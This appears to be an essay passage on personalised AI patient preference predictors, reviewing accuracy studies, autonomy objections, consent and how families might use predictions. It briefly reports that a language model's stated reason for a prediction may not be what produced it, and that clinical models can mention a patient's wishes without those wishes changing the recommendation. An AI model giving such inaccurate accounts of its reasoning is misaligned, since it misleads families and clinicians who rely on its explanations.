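Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, propose a personalised version to deal with this. Developers would fine-tune a language model on one person's data, which means continuing its training on that person's text until its answers reflect it. The text could include emails, blog posts, medical records and transcribed conversations with doctors. People could also provide data by filling in questionnaires or playing games made up of difficult choices, and relatives could supply information if the patient had left too little. Developers could give a medical questionnaire more weight than a shopping history by training the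 model on it more often.

The model would predict which treatment S would choose, how she would want others to reach the decision, and how certain she would be. It might predict that she would want the feeding to continue even though most women like her would not.

### What the accuracy tests measured

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (April 2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They point to a similar system built by two of their critics, Starke and Jox. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes that system, which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used demographic data, another used the kind of data found in health records,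 and a third used richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted people's answers better than their partners did, with up to 70.6% accuracy.

This is good evidence that software can do at least as well as relatives on one important question. It is weaker evidence about the personalised proposal, because none of the three versions was a language model trained on somebody's writing. The participants were also answering a survey, and they might choose differently in a hospital bed.

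Tests of language models are less encouraging. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports that GPT-4 predicted about 70% of choices between treatments. In one experiment its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. But in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues say that the earlier 70% result came from predicting average choices, using data in which people's preferences were much alike. They considered it unclear whether language models could predict the choices of individuals whose preferences differ, which a personalised predictor would need to do.

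*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict how individual people would answer another question, which of two patients should receive a kidney. Showing the models 20 of a person's decisions hardly helped them predict the rest. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also say they were undecided. The examples therefore contained enough information, but the language models couldn't extract it from a prompt, though fine-tuning might work better.

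The highest figure comes from the National University of Singapore, which employs some of the people who made the proposal. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype that learned their priorities from structured scenarios. It doesn't report how many people took part or how often a simple guess would have agreed with them. The figure would also mean less if participants saw the prototype's suggestion before they answered.

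Starke and Jox worry that even a fine-tuned model might revert to opinions that were common in its original training data. A tester could check for this by changing the patient's stated values and seeing whether the recommendation changes. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), which studies how clinical language models respond to patients' preferences, has the models rate the aggressiveness of their recommended treatment from 1 to 5. The models also report whether they acknowledged the patient's values and, separately, whether those values influenced the recommendation. The ratings are better evidence than these reports, since a model can mention a patient's wishes without changing its recommendation.

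Tests on real patients can also be biased by who survives. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes a project at Harborview, an American hospital, that is still at the conceptual stage. Its target is to predict correctly about two thirds of the time, which is no better than relatives do. The researcher can check a prediction only if the patient survives and recovers enough to confirm it. These patients are probably more likely than others to approve of their treatment, so a predictor that favoured treatment would look more accurate than it was.

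Accurate records can also lead to wrong predictions about what a patient wants. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A program trained on those orders could mistake a patient's distrust of doctors for a wish to be resuscitated.

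### Is a correct prediction the patient's choice?

Suppose the program overcomes these problems and correctly predicts that S would have wanted the feeding to continue, so her doctors continue it. Philosophers disagree about whether this respects her autonomy.

The argument that it does is that S can no longer choose, so doing what she would have chosen is the closest anyone can come to honouring her choice. If a decision only has to serve her preferences, this is enough.

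But a coin toss could also have produced the right answer, and few people would say that deciding that way respected S. Critics of the original predictor conclude that the basis of the decision matters too. The strictest version of this view, which Earp and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Stephen John, allows only the reasons and evidence that the patient would have considered. S might have considered her faith, her marriage or her fear of being a burden, but she is unlikely to have considered whether most women of 26 refuse feeding tubes.

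The personalised version partly answers this objection because it uses what S wrote. Earp and colleagues imagine a program citing an email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in the condition of his friend's father, who could no longer communicate after a stroke. John's relatives could read the email and decide how much it proves. They would need to, because a language model's stated reason for a prediction may not be what produced it.

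Starke and Jox argue that respecting a patient's autonomy requires someone to understand and apply the patient's own reasoning. This takes "rich relational and narrative experience" of the person, so they don't think using personal data is enough. Earp and colleagues answer with the example of a grandfather who wouldn't want treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery. They argue that knowing this helps his family even if the family doesn't know why he felt that way.

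That is a good answer to the demand for understanding, but the example is most convincing if we imagine that the grandfather had thought about comas and told somebody his decision, which his family then passes on. The predictor is for patients like S, who may never have thought about feeding tubes, so it would supply a choice that nobody had made.

If Ruth Chang is right that people settle some hard choices only by committing themselves to an option, S may not have had a preference to find. Her emails might still show what she would probably have chosen, just as we can often guess which job a friend will take. But we wouldn't accept the job for the friend just because we were confident in our guess.

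### "Families guess too"

One could reply that we would have to if the friend were unconscious and somebody had to answer that day. S's husband and parents can't consult a decision she never made either. Earp and colleagues argue that critics hold the software to a standard that no human surrogate meets. They are right that a prediction need not be certain, and when someone has to guess, a more accurate guess is preferable.

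This defends using the predictor, but it doesn't show that a correct guess amounts to the patient's choice. The husband's guess may not amount to that either. But he may still have a claim to decide, because S might have wanted him to do it even if he got it wrong. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. Most people therefore seem to care more about getting the right treatment, but one in five is a large minority, and nobody can ask S whether she belongs to it.

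Consent in advance is a stronger reply. If S had asked for a predictor while she was well, using it would carry out her own decision, much as an agent with a signed mandate carries out its principal's. She could have allowed it to use her medical questionnaires but not her social media posts, and said how much weight it should have against her husband's opinion. This would also answer the philosopher Mainz's objection that people have preferences about how others work out their wishes as well as about the treatment.

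Few people plan for incapacity. Those who would sign up for a predictor are probably the same people who would write an advance directive, and S had written nothing. For patients like her, Earp and colleagues list four options: asking relatives for permission, using only public information, going ahead without consent, or not using a predictor at all. They don't choose between these, but they say that existing law and ethical standards should apply at first.

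Ballantyne and Style, two of the commentators they discuss, suggest a more promising use of the technology. The program could draft an advance directive while the person is still well and can correct any answers they disagree with, which S can't do. The directive would be the person's own decision, provided they read the draft before approving it. The Singapore team has moved in a similar direction and now calls its system a "patient co-pilot" that shows users where their priorities conflict.

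### A second opinion for the surrogate

Earp and colleagues want the prediction to inform a human surrogate in most cases where the patient can no longer decide. Others, including Hubbard and Greenblum, argue that a predictor should replace relatives if it is more accurate and less biased.

A rough calculation shows what a surrogate could learn from it. Suppose a treatment decision has two options, a relative picks the patient's preferred one 68% of the time, the predictor does so 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated.

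| | Share of cases | Relative is right | Predictor is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| They disagree | 43% | 48% | 52% |

The family can be considerably more confident when the two agree, but when they disagree, the prediction gives almost no help in deciding who is right. In practice, both would tend to miss an unusual wish, so their mistakes would probably overlap and agreement would be less reassuring than the table suggests.

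S's family already disagrees, and the prediction would support either her husband or her parents. The other side would find it hard to keep objecting to a program presented as speaking for S. The family would still formally decide, but a predictor that is wrong three times in ten would in effect have settled the dispute. Biller-Andorno and colleagues, also among the critics, argue that a predictor should clearly outperform surrogates before anyone uses it to resolve disagreements between them.

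Earp and colleagues accept that a language model can sound much more confident than it should, and suggest that it state how confident it is. The order in which a family sees the information could also matter. Relatives could write down their own view first, then read the relevant passages from S's emails, and see the prediction last. None of the studies above tested this.

The passages may be the most useful part. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* states the difficulty in its title. If S wrote clearly about feeding tubes, her family can read what she wrote, and if she didn't, the program has to extrapolate from her remarks about other things. But her family can't read 40,000 emails during a week at the hospital, so software that found the three relevant ones would help them even if it made no prediction.

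A prediction could also relieve some of the relatives' distress. That relief is valuable, but it may come either from better evidence or from the feeling that the program has taken over. The second becomes more likely as hospitals automate. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) describes networks of AI agents in which one agent's output becomes the next one's input. In such a network, the agent that plans S's treatment could take a prediction as an instruction when it was meant as advice for her husband.

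*AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using predictions to improve best-interests decisions instead. S's probable wishes would count alongside her chances of recovery and any suffering, and nobody would have to claim that she had chosen. But her doctors' idea of what is good for her could outweigh a wish she really held, which substituted judgment is supposed to prevent.
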